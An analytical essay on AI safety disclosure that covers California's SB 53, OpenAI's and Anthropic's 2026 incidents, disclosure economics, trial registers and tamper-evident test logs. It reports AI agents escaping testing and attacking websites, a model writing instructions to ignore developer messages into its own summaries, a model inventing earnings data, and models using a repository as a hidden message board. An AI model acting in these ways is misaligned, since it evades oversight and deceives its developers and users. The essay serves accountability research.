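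OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. The system cards did contain assessments under that framework, including a "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber abilities.

This answer is reasonable for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, which the Preparedness Framework covers, but weaker for the other two categories. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under that framework in 2025, and Midas says the framework has no assessment for loss of control. Loss of control matters more under SB 53, because the law lists a model evading its developer's control as one way catastrophic risk can arise. If OpenAI assigned a loss-of-control tier and left it out, the law's duty to summarise results seems to apply. If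 it assigned no tier, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI might avoid both conclusions by showing that its cards assessed the same risk under another name.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over its testing incidents. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on breaches of other statutes, so the case may still rely on SB 53. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

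### Who found the incidents of 2026

OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control of the agents in July until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks.

OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

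The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the wiki posts weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) similar to cases it had already shared, and a spokesperson said its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI also said the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had signed the EU Code, which does set deadlines, but The Next Web points out that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't clearly fit the Code's categories of breach or serious harm.

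On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into its own working summaries. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model searched public code for leaked access keys, then invented earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In a third case, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them.

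OpenAI described the disclosures as voluntary. The incident in which a model tried to disregard its developer's messages comes closest to SB 53's deception category, but that category also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company that would have to report the incident judges whether it meets that requirement.

When OpenAI disclosed the six incidents, it also announced deadlines for disclosing future ones. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which will often involve third parties, take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay any case. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if their proposal to disclose is overruled. The six-day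 and 12-day deadlines are shorter than the 11 months it took for the oldest of the six incidents to come out. But OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident and which track it belongs on, and outsiders cannot see the cases it rejects.

Anthropic found the false police tip in its own logs on 28 September. On 9 October, the day the police went public, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the tip, because the tip caused no death or injury and the model that sent it may be too small to meet the law's computing threshold.

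Even if California's law had applied, Anthropic could have met its deadline, because the 15 days start at discovery and would have ended on 13 October. A 72-hour rule like Illinois's would have moved the deadline to about 1 October, but neither rule would have made the company find the tip sooner.

| Incident | Who noticed it | When it became public | Did SB 53 clearly require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
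| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | July 2026 | No |
| Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI, then outside researchers | 4 September 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's six cases | OpenAI | 16 September 2026 | No |
| False police tip | Anthropic | 9 October 2026 | No |

Outsiders uncovered the first two because the agents left traces on other people's systems. For behaviour that stays inside a company, the public depends on the company to look for it and report it.

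Bonta's lawsuit suggests that many more cases remain undisclosed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI allegedly answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire dates one of the subpoenas to 30 September.

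These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the suit portrays it. A company spokesperson said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem at every major AI lab, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

Dividing the six September cases by 80 gives 7.5%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of incidents OpenAI disclosed because the two figures may be counts of different things. Inventing earnings data is misalignment but perhaps not a loss of control, and one published report can cover many separate events. OpenAI had also disclosed other incidents before September. To calculate the share disclosed, an outsider would need a list of the 80 events and the rule OpenAI used to count them, which is close to what the attorney general says he asked for.

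### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a test or incident that never reached the public or a regulator. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. SB 53 also forbids retaliation for these reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

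California's SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine nonetheless presents similar rules in Illinois as an advance on California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

SB 53 makes it much safer for employees to report some omissions. The Institute for Law & AI explains that older California law already protected any employee who reported a legal violation. SB 53 made it illegal to hide a critical safety incident or publish a misleading safety statement, so reports of either are now protected too. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if they turn out to be wrong.

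Employees who report an omission have less protection when it is lawful. If a danger involves no legal violation, SB 53 protects an employee who reports it only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this group could be a large share of a company's staff or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also meet the catastrophic threshold, so a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. An engineer who knew that the company had withheld 28 unflattering but undramatic test results might have neither a violation nor a catastrophic danger to report.

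These rules do not protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack and evaluate models, because legislators removed them from the bill. The rules do not protect outside evaluation firms either. If a company retaliates against a worker, the state can fine it only $10,000, but the worker can also sue for damages.

Speaking to the press is riskier still, because SB 53 protects reports to government or to managers but not to journalists, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. A report to the attorney general may therefore stay confidential for a long time. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of whistleblower reports, but the summary need not name the companies.

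Whistleblowers can also report only what someone inside the company has noticed, so they could not have exposed the false police tip before Anthropic found it.

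## What an audience can infer from silence

Outsiders can sometimes learn from a missing result. If a developer usually publishes its scores on a test and leaves them out one year, readers may suspect that the scores were bad. Economists have worked out when this suspicion is justified, and when it is strong enough to make a company publish bad results voluntarily. Their models mostly concern sellers and company managers, but the reasoning applies to anyone who holds evidence and wants to make a good impression.

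### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as it likes but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says a box holds "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

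The same thing happens with test results. Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all five scores are equally likely, and everyone knows that the developer has its score. If developers always kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 3. A developer with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, silence implies a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a developer with a 3 publishes too. Silence then implies a 1 or 2, which average 1.5, so a developer with a 2 also publishes. Only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain, so readers can take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

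Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can be as vague as he likes about each but can't lie. In equilibrium, when the buyer's beliefs fit the salesman's behaviour and neither gains by acting differently, the buyer learns everything relevant. This is because the salesman could always reveal everything, so his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If some estimates were higher than under full disclosure, none would be lower to offset them and the average would be too high, so every estimate must be the same as under full disclosure.

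The argument depends on five premises:

- The audience knows that the company has the result.
- The company cannot lie, and the audience can check a result once it sees it.
- Publishing costs the company almost nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good.
- The audience understands the company's motives and reads silence accordingly.

AI developers often have reasons for silence that break the third premise, such as the risk of publishing details that would help someone make a weapon. Even a small downside to publishing can keep results hidden. Suppose results are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and publishing has a downside of c for the developer on the same scale. If developers hide everything below t, the hidden results average t/2. A developer with a result of t is indifferent between publishing and hiding it when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. A downside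 of 0.05 therefore keeps the worst 10% of results hidden, even though everyone knows they exist.

The fourth premise is also doubtful for AI. A high score on a hacking test may worry a regulator but impress customers who want a capable model. When a company withholds such a score, readers can't simply assume the worst, because it isn't clear whether the company would want to hide a high score or a low one.

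Grossman showed that buyers can infer quality from a warranty when they cannot check it directly. A carmaker may be unable to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will suspect a carmaker that offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly promise to pay a penalty if an unreported test ever came to light, and readers could be suspicious if it refused. The comparison is imperfect because a car's owner notices a breakdown, whereas an unreported test may never be discovered, so a dishonest developer could make the promise with little risk of paying.

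The first premise is the most problematic. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but outsiders can rarely check such a claim of completeness.

### When the audience is unsure that a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that investors' uncertainty leads to partial disclosure, in which managers publish good news and withhold bad news.

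A simple case shows how much developers can hide. A model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, the developer has a test result that reveals the quality exactly. Otherwise it has no result and can't prove this. Readers know p, and the developer wants them to think as well of the model as possible.

The developer hides any result below some threshold t. Silence can then arise in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the model's average quality is 1/2. With probability p × t there is a result below t, and the average quality is t/2. Readers who see nothing should therefore estimate the quality as:

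[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives:

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − p, the equation becomes t² = s²(1 − t)². Taking square roots gives t = s(1 − t), and so:

t = s / (1 + s)

*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) states Jung and Kwon's condition for any distribution of quality. The condition is that (1 − p)(m − t) equals p times the integral of F up to t, where m is average quality and F(x) is the chance that quality is below x. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, m is 1/2 and the integral is t²/2, which gives the same answer.

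The chance that a silent developer is hiding something also takes a simple form, 1 − s.

| Chance that a result exists (p) | Threshold below which developers hide results (t) | Chance that silence hides a result (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Developers can hide the worst 41% of results when readers think a result is as likely to exist as not, but only the worst 9% when readers are 99% sure that one exists. In the first case, most silent developers really do have nothing to report. Making it known that a developer ran a test therefore pushes it to disclose all but the worst results, even if nobody orders it to publish them. A public register that lists tests in advance would make readers more confident that results exist. A specific promise in a safety framework also does this, which is why OpenAI's missing risk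 tiers drew more suspicion than the absence of a test that nobody expected.

The last few hidden results are hard to eliminate, however, because t depends on the square root of readers' doubt that a result exists. Reducing the share of hidden results to 1% would require readers to be about 99.99% sure that one exists. Suspicion also hurts developers that truly have no result. At p = 90%, readers value a silent developer's model at 0.24, although the models of these developers average 0.5.

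Later events can expose a hidden result. Kwon describes managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. For example, a developer might hide a score of 0.3 if its audience would assume 0.41 from its silence. If an outside laboratory then published evidence suggesting a score of 0.2, the developer would want to publish its 0.3, and the date on the result would show that the developer had withheld it.

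### Many results, some withheld

A system card usually contains many results. Milgrom considered a salesman with N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose the hypothetical developer that ran 40 tests published its 12 best scores, and each score was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The published scores would average about 0.84, and the lowest would typically be about 0.71. A reader who knows that the developer ran 40 tests can infer that the other 28 scores lie below 0.71 and average about 0.35, so the average of all 40 is about 0.5. A reader who thinks the developer ran only 12 tests will think the overall average is about 0.84, even though every published score is accurate.

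Milgrom suggested treating N as unknown to the buyer but did not pursue the idea. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, modelled a similar problem in which an arbitrator must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff, using evidence that the two sides choose to submit. The arbitrator can verify what they submit but not how much they know, so the unravelling argument, in Shin's words, "has no force". The arbitrator can still reach a reasoned decision, but not by assuming the worst about every gap. Courts sometimes go further and draw an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence.

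Suppose a developer might have run any of 40 tests. It ran each with probability p, each result was equally likely to be good or bad, and the results were independent. The developer publishes its 12 good results and nothing else. Each of the other 28 tests either was not run or went badly, and the chance that it went badly is p / (2 − p). If p is 50%, readers should expect about nine hidden bad results. If p is 90%, they should expect about 23. They still can't tell which tests went badly, and a bad result on a biological weapons test matters more than one on a spelling test.

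Knowing a total can also make readers too suspicious. Milgrom's reasoning implies that the undisclosed incidents among OpenAI's alleged 80 or more losses of control are at least as bad as the worst one it has disclosed. But a company may leave out minor incidents because they are dull, or stay quiet about both serious and minor ones because it is facing a lawsuit. Readers can tell from the total that there are more incidents to ask about, but not how bad those incidents are.

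### Choosing not to test

In 1985 the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a duty to publish test results may make a seller less likely to test. Without the duty, a seller that can test cheaply and in secret cannot credibly claim to have no results. If it publishes nothing, buyers assume that it tested and did badly, so it might as well test and publish. When sellers obey a duty to publish, buyers believe a seller that says it has no results, so it can safely choose not to test.

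Whether a developer benefits from not testing depends on how the audience treats an untested model. Suppose a regulator allows a developer to release a model if its expected safety score is at least 0.4, and scores are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. An untested model has an expected score of 0.5 and always passes, while a tested model fails 40% of the time, so a developer that must publish its results would rather not test. If the regulator raises the threshold to 0.6, an untested model never passes and a tested one passes 40% of the time, so the developer tests. A duty to publish therefore needs to come with a duty to test, or with a rule that treats untested models as unsafe. California's SB 53 only partly does this, because developers decide how often to assess internal use.

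In Steven Shavell's 1994 model, sellers may also face different costs of learning about their products, and buyers can't observe those costs. In the uniform example, suppose half of developers find testing cheap enough to be worthwhile. Buyers then value a silent developer's model at 0.41. A developer that tests can publish any result above 0.41 and hide the rest, so its model is valued at 0.59 on average, a gain of about 0.17 from testing. If every developer had to publish its results, and buyers believed those that said they had not tested, tested and untested models would both be valued at 0.5 on average, and testing would bring no gain. The freedom to hide bad results is therefore part of the incentive to test. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before their customers do, so a duty to publish would not necessarily stop them.

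A developer can also test only as hard as it needs to. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who secretly decides how much to learn. In one example, there is a 25% chance that the truth favours the sender. The sender can stay silent or, if its evidence is strong enough, prove that the chance is at least 50%. The audience rewards the sender if it believes the chance is at least 40%, and triples the reward if it believes the chance is at least 80%.

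The sender would do best if the audience trusted it to run a demanding test, in which a good result raises the chance to 80%. But the audience can't see which test the sender ran, and the sender would be tempted to switch to an easier test that produces a passing result more often. Because the audience expects this, the sender runs a test just strong enough to prove a 50% chance, and the audience believes exactly that. The audience learns everything the sender found out, which isn't much.

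Escudé then adds a stricter grade that requires proof of at least 90%. The sender now runs a tougher test, and its expected reward rises from 0.5 to about 0.83. By the same logic, a developer that reports only whether its model passed a low bar has little reason to test beyond that bar, and a higher grade could give honest developers a reason to run tougher tests. Escudé also finds that an audience stops taking claims of ignorance at face value once it knows the sender could prove good news.

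### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires people to notice that silence is bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. One participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, the receiver. The sender could not lie about the number. The receiver then guessed it and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, only a 1 should stay hidden, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

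Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, so those who withheld low numbers were exploiting mistakes they expected receivers to make, rather than simply misunderstanding the game.

The finding applies to receivers who did not get repeated feedback. Readers of system cards similarly rarely find out what a company left out, so they have little chance to learn from their errors. Regulators and professional analysts may do better than laboratory participants because they deal with the same few companies repeatedly.

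A few naive readers can let a developer hide as much as doubt about whether a result exists can. Suppose everyone knows there is a result, but a share n of readers treat silence as neutral, valuing it at 0.5. The rest correctly value it at t/2, the average of the results below the disclosure threshold t. If the developer cares about average opinion, it is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t = n/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n / (1 + n). If one reader in ten is naive, the developer can hide the worst 9% of results, the same share as when no reader is naive but all think there is a 1% chance that no result exists. If half the readers are naive, it can hide the worst third.

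Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, also describe earlier research in which unravelling failed because receivers were naive. Requiring companies to disclose does not remove the problem if they can choose how to present the information. In Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), *Complex Disclosure*, senders had to report the truth but could make their reports as complicated as they liked. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them.

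The format of a disclosure may help readers notice what is missing. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* extends the 2021 experiment to products with several attributes, and suggests that people may understand why a sender hid one attribute when they can see that the sender revealed others. A developer that listed all 40 of its tests and left 28 results blank might therefore prompt more questions than one that published the same 12 results without mentioning the other 28 tests.

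## Registers and logs that fix the full list in advance

If a developer planned 40 tests and its system card reports 12, readers who know the total can ask about the other 28. A developer that gives the total only after seeing the results can choose which tests to count. A register avoids this by listing each test before anyone knows its result. It also makes readers more confident that a missing result exists. Medical researchers have used public registers widely since 2005, and their experience shows what such a list can expose and what it can miss.

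### Clinical trial registers

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if the researchers had entered it in a public register by the time the first patient enrolled. Registers then held only a small proportion of trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register because, as Drazen, Frizelle and colleagues (2005) noted, many had not done so at the start.

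According to *The ICMJE and URM*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors accepted a clinical trial register only if a not-for-profit organisation ran it and anyone could search it free online. The committee required a minimum set of details for each entry and later adopted a World Health Organization list of 20 fields. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act added a duty to report trial results.

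The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, also keeps its own list of trials. A company seeking approval must register the trials it intends to rely on, specify its methods in advance, and report the results those methods produced, along with the raw data. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files to identify 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then searched the medical literature for each trial and asked the manufacturer about any they couldn't find.

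| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. Journals published 69% of the FDA's trials overall, but 97% of the positive ones and only 39% of the rest. Turner and colleagues also calculated that the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

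A bare list of trials would have exposed the 23 unpublished ones, but not the 11 that journals presented as positive. In each of those 11, the drug showed no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome the company had named in advance. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and the other two gave more prominence to a favourable one. An entry therefore has to state what the researchers will measure, not only that the trial exists.

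### Where registration leaks

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same title, with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals in a form that agreed with the FDA, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%) did. The other 8 went unpublished or appeared in a more favourable form. Reporting had still improved a good deal, as the figure for negative trials of the older drugs was 11% by their count (the table above gives 8%).

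Of the 30 trials on their list, all 22 with a public registry number reached a journal in some form, but six of the other eight did not. This doesn't prove that registration made companies publish, because the numbers are small and some of the eight may have started before the journals' rule took effect. But someone who checked the journals only against the public registers would have missed all six unpublished trials, which came to light because the FDA had a fuller list.

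*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), which accompanies a guideline for reporting randomised trials, credits the editors' rule with a substantial increase in registration. However, some researchers still register late, and *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* warns that journals weaken the incentive to comply when they don't enforce the penalty. It suggests that journals require each article to give the registration date and the date the first participant enrolled, which would let readers spot late registration.

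Strict enforcement can work against the purpose of registration, though. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, imagined an editor who receives an unregistered trial. The rule requires the editor to reject it, but its purpose is to get every trial reported, and a rejection may leave this one unpublished. Publishing the trial with a clear "unregistered" label would avoid this but weaken the penalty for not registering.

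### What an AI register would contain

An entry for an AI evaluation could be short. The hypothetical developer with 40 tests might file this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Every saved checkpoint and the release version, with safeguards off |
| Test | 100 questions on planning a dangerous laboratory procedure |
| Planned effort | Ten runs per version, with web search and two hours per run |
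| Reasons to drop a run | Server failure only |
| Threshold | An average score of 60% or more triggers extra safeguards |
| Date | 3 March, before training ended |

If a company registered the planned number of runs in advance, a dropped run would be detectable. Registering a description of the planned effort would make it harder to present a low-effort test as a serious one. If the company also registered its threshold for concern, it couldn't see a score of 65% and then decide that only 70% was worrying.

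The medical editors' requirements suggest that a public body or a nonprofit should keep the register and that anyone should be able to search it. Some entries would be too sensitive to publish in full, so the keeper could publish their numbers and dates while a government body held the text. That body could be an AI institute or California's emergency services office, which already receives confidential risk summaries.

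It is less clear what would make companies take part. Medical researchers need journals to publish their work and drug companies need FDA approval, but AI developers publish their own system cards. Customers, insurers, auditors or legislators could insist on registration, but they would face a worse form of Habibzadeh's problem. If regulators ignored every unregistered result, a developer could keep an alarming result from counting by not registering the test beforehand. Regulators would do better to count the result and hold the missing registration against the company.

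The number of runs is another difficulty. If the developer runs each of its 40 tests under five settings on 25 checkpoints, that makes 5,000 runs, and nobody will write 5,000 entries by hand. But 40 plans could cover them all, each specifying 125 runs so that outsiders know how many to expect. Informal tests are harder to register because engineers may try thousands of prompts in a week without any plan. A workable register would probably leave these out and cover only tests that the developer will use to decide on a release or cite in public. It would then miss anything alarming that an engineer might find in an informal test.

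A developer could also run a test privately, see a favourable score, and only then register the test and run it again. This would be harder to do in a drug trial, which starts visibly when the first patient enrols and can take months or years. An AI test may take minutes and involve nobody outside the company. Registering before training ends would help, because the finished model would not yet exist, although earlier checkpoints would give a good idea of the result. Alternatively, an outside body could write the questions and release them only after the developer had filed its entry.

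### What current reporting standards ask

Two reporting schemes already cover some of this information. One of them, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, of which at most 23 can apply to any one test. Under these criteria, a company should name the exact model version and give the number of runs. It should also report results under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it tried none. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routinely reporting these variations will discourage cherry-picking.

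For full marks, a company must also say what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk, and whether it registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. It may change its mind later if it says so. On a literal reading, a company that did not register its interpretation could still get full marks, because it only has to say whether it did.

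The criterion on runs has a larger gap because it covers only the number of runs included in the published statistics, not the total the developer carried out. A developer that ran a test ten times, discarded two runs and reported "eight runs" would satisfy it. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to judge the quality of a single document, so a reader who applies it has nothing else to compare the document with.

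Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, come closer to asking about completeness. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a long checklist. One question reads, "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Others cover how the evaluator deals with the risk of unreported evaluations, whether it kept full logs (including failures and retries), and what departures from the plan it made and when. A developer that answered these questions honestly would reveal most of the forms of selection that outsiders find hardest to see.

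Reuel and colleagues also built a public database of about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its field for a link to a benchmark's preregistration is filled for 0.0% of the benchmarks. An empty field may mean only that nobody supplied a link, but there is little sign that preregistration is common. The database leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so it can show that a score lacks context but cannot list the runs from which the developer chose it.

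### How hashes, timestamps and append-only logs work

A developer may want to register a plan without revealing it, perhaps because competitors would learn from it. Reuel and colleagues' checklist mentions one solution, which is to publish a hash of the plan. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. The procedure has four steps:

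1. The developer writes its plan and adds a long random string, so that outsiders can't work out the plan by hashing likely guesses.
2. It computes the hash and sends only that code to the register.
3. The register's keeper adds the date and publishes both. This is the timestamp, and it is worth little if the developer supplies the date itself.
4. After the test, the developer reveals the plan and the random string. Anyone can hash them again and check that the code matches.

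A match proves that the plan existed by the date on the timestamp and has not changed since, but the developer could have run the test before that date.

An append-only log applies the same idea to a series of entries. People can add to the log, but they can't alter or remove an old entry without leaving evidence. Each entry gets a code computed from that entry and the previous code. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the new score, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the starting code is 1 and a model scores 62, 81, 58 and 70 in four runs of a dangerous-capability test.

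| Run | Score | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 31 × 1 + 62 = 93 | 093 |
| 2 | 81 | 31 × 93 + 81 = 2,964 | 964 |
| 3 | 58 | 31 × 964 + 58 = 29,942 | 942 |
| 4 | 70 | 31 × 942 + 70 = 29,272 | 272 |

The developer sends the final code, 272, to an outside body. Later it changes the 81 to 41. The codes for runs 2, 3 and 4 become 924, 702 and 832, so the final code no longer matches the one the outside body holds. If the developer deletes run 2 instead, the final code becomes 241, which doesn't match either.

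The toy version is easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible codes, so a little trial and error would turn up other scores that end in 272. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible codes, which makes trial and error impractical. Outsiders still need to hold a recent code, because otherwise the developer could rewrite the whole log and recalculate every code. They also need to compare their codes, in case the developer shows one log to its auditor and another to a regulator.

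None of this proves that the log is complete. If the developer ran the test six times and entered only four of the runs, the codes would still be consistent. A score can also be false when it is entered, and the log will preserve it unchanged.

A developer could register three sealed plans, with thresholds of 50%, 60% and 70%, and reveal only the one that suits the result. If the log is public and numbered, anyone can see that the other two entries remain unopened. The log's keeper could require developers to open every entry by a fixed date, or to open it only for an auditor if the contents are dangerous.

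Developers can make omissions harder by having the testing software log runs automatically, so that the people who run the tests don't decide which ones to record. The software could write one entry when a run starts and another when it ends. If someone abandoned a run after seeing bad early answers, the log would have a start entry with no matching end entry. Staff could still run a test with other software, so an auditor might compare the log with records of how much computing power the company used.

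### Listing the models a company uses internally

A register could also cover internal deployments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples include AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core systems. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under the new definition, a company can't shorten its list by releasing a model publicly, though it might still argue that a particular task isn't privileged.

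They sort the information that developers should disclose into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; how the models differ from public ones; their share of the company's internal computing |
| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
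| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; how the company tried to defeat its own safeguards; results of misalignment tests |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour |

Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card because system cards follow product releases, and a company may use a model for months of research that never leads to a release. They leave others to define a "significant change". One proposal they discuss is to update the report whenever something invalidates the company's previous argument that its internal use is safe. They add that a company should report any new privileged use, even if it thinks the old argument still covers that use.

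Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures omits the number of internal deployments active at once, the figure that would help most with checking completeness. They considered asking for it, and for how long each deployment had run, but judged both less important than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That may be right for assessing danger, but without a total, a reader can't tell whether the answers cover every model or only the well-behaved ones. They expect companies to compile an inventory anyway to write the reports, so publishing the count would add little work. They also suggest calculating the share of computing as an average over the month before publication, which in a 90-day report would leave out the first two months.

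They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody could check. Even so, they think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead", because the safety frameworks SB 53 requires create a written record that regulators can use if a company's claims later turn out to be false or incomplete.

This argument is more convincing about false statements than about omissions. A safety framework doesn't list deployments, so it can't contradict a report that leaves one out. A written record deters a company from omitting something only if somebody is likely to discover the omission. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation becomes an expected fine of at most $100,000. A company might well pay that to keep a research strategy from its competitors.

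Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several reasons companies might hold back information. Revealing weak safeguards, or models that work with little supervision, could damage a company's reputation or attract regulators. Pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, and frequent updates could tempt them to rush a report or fill it in improperly. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and limit public embarrassment, but a company that feared the regulator's reaction would still have a reason to leave a deployment out.

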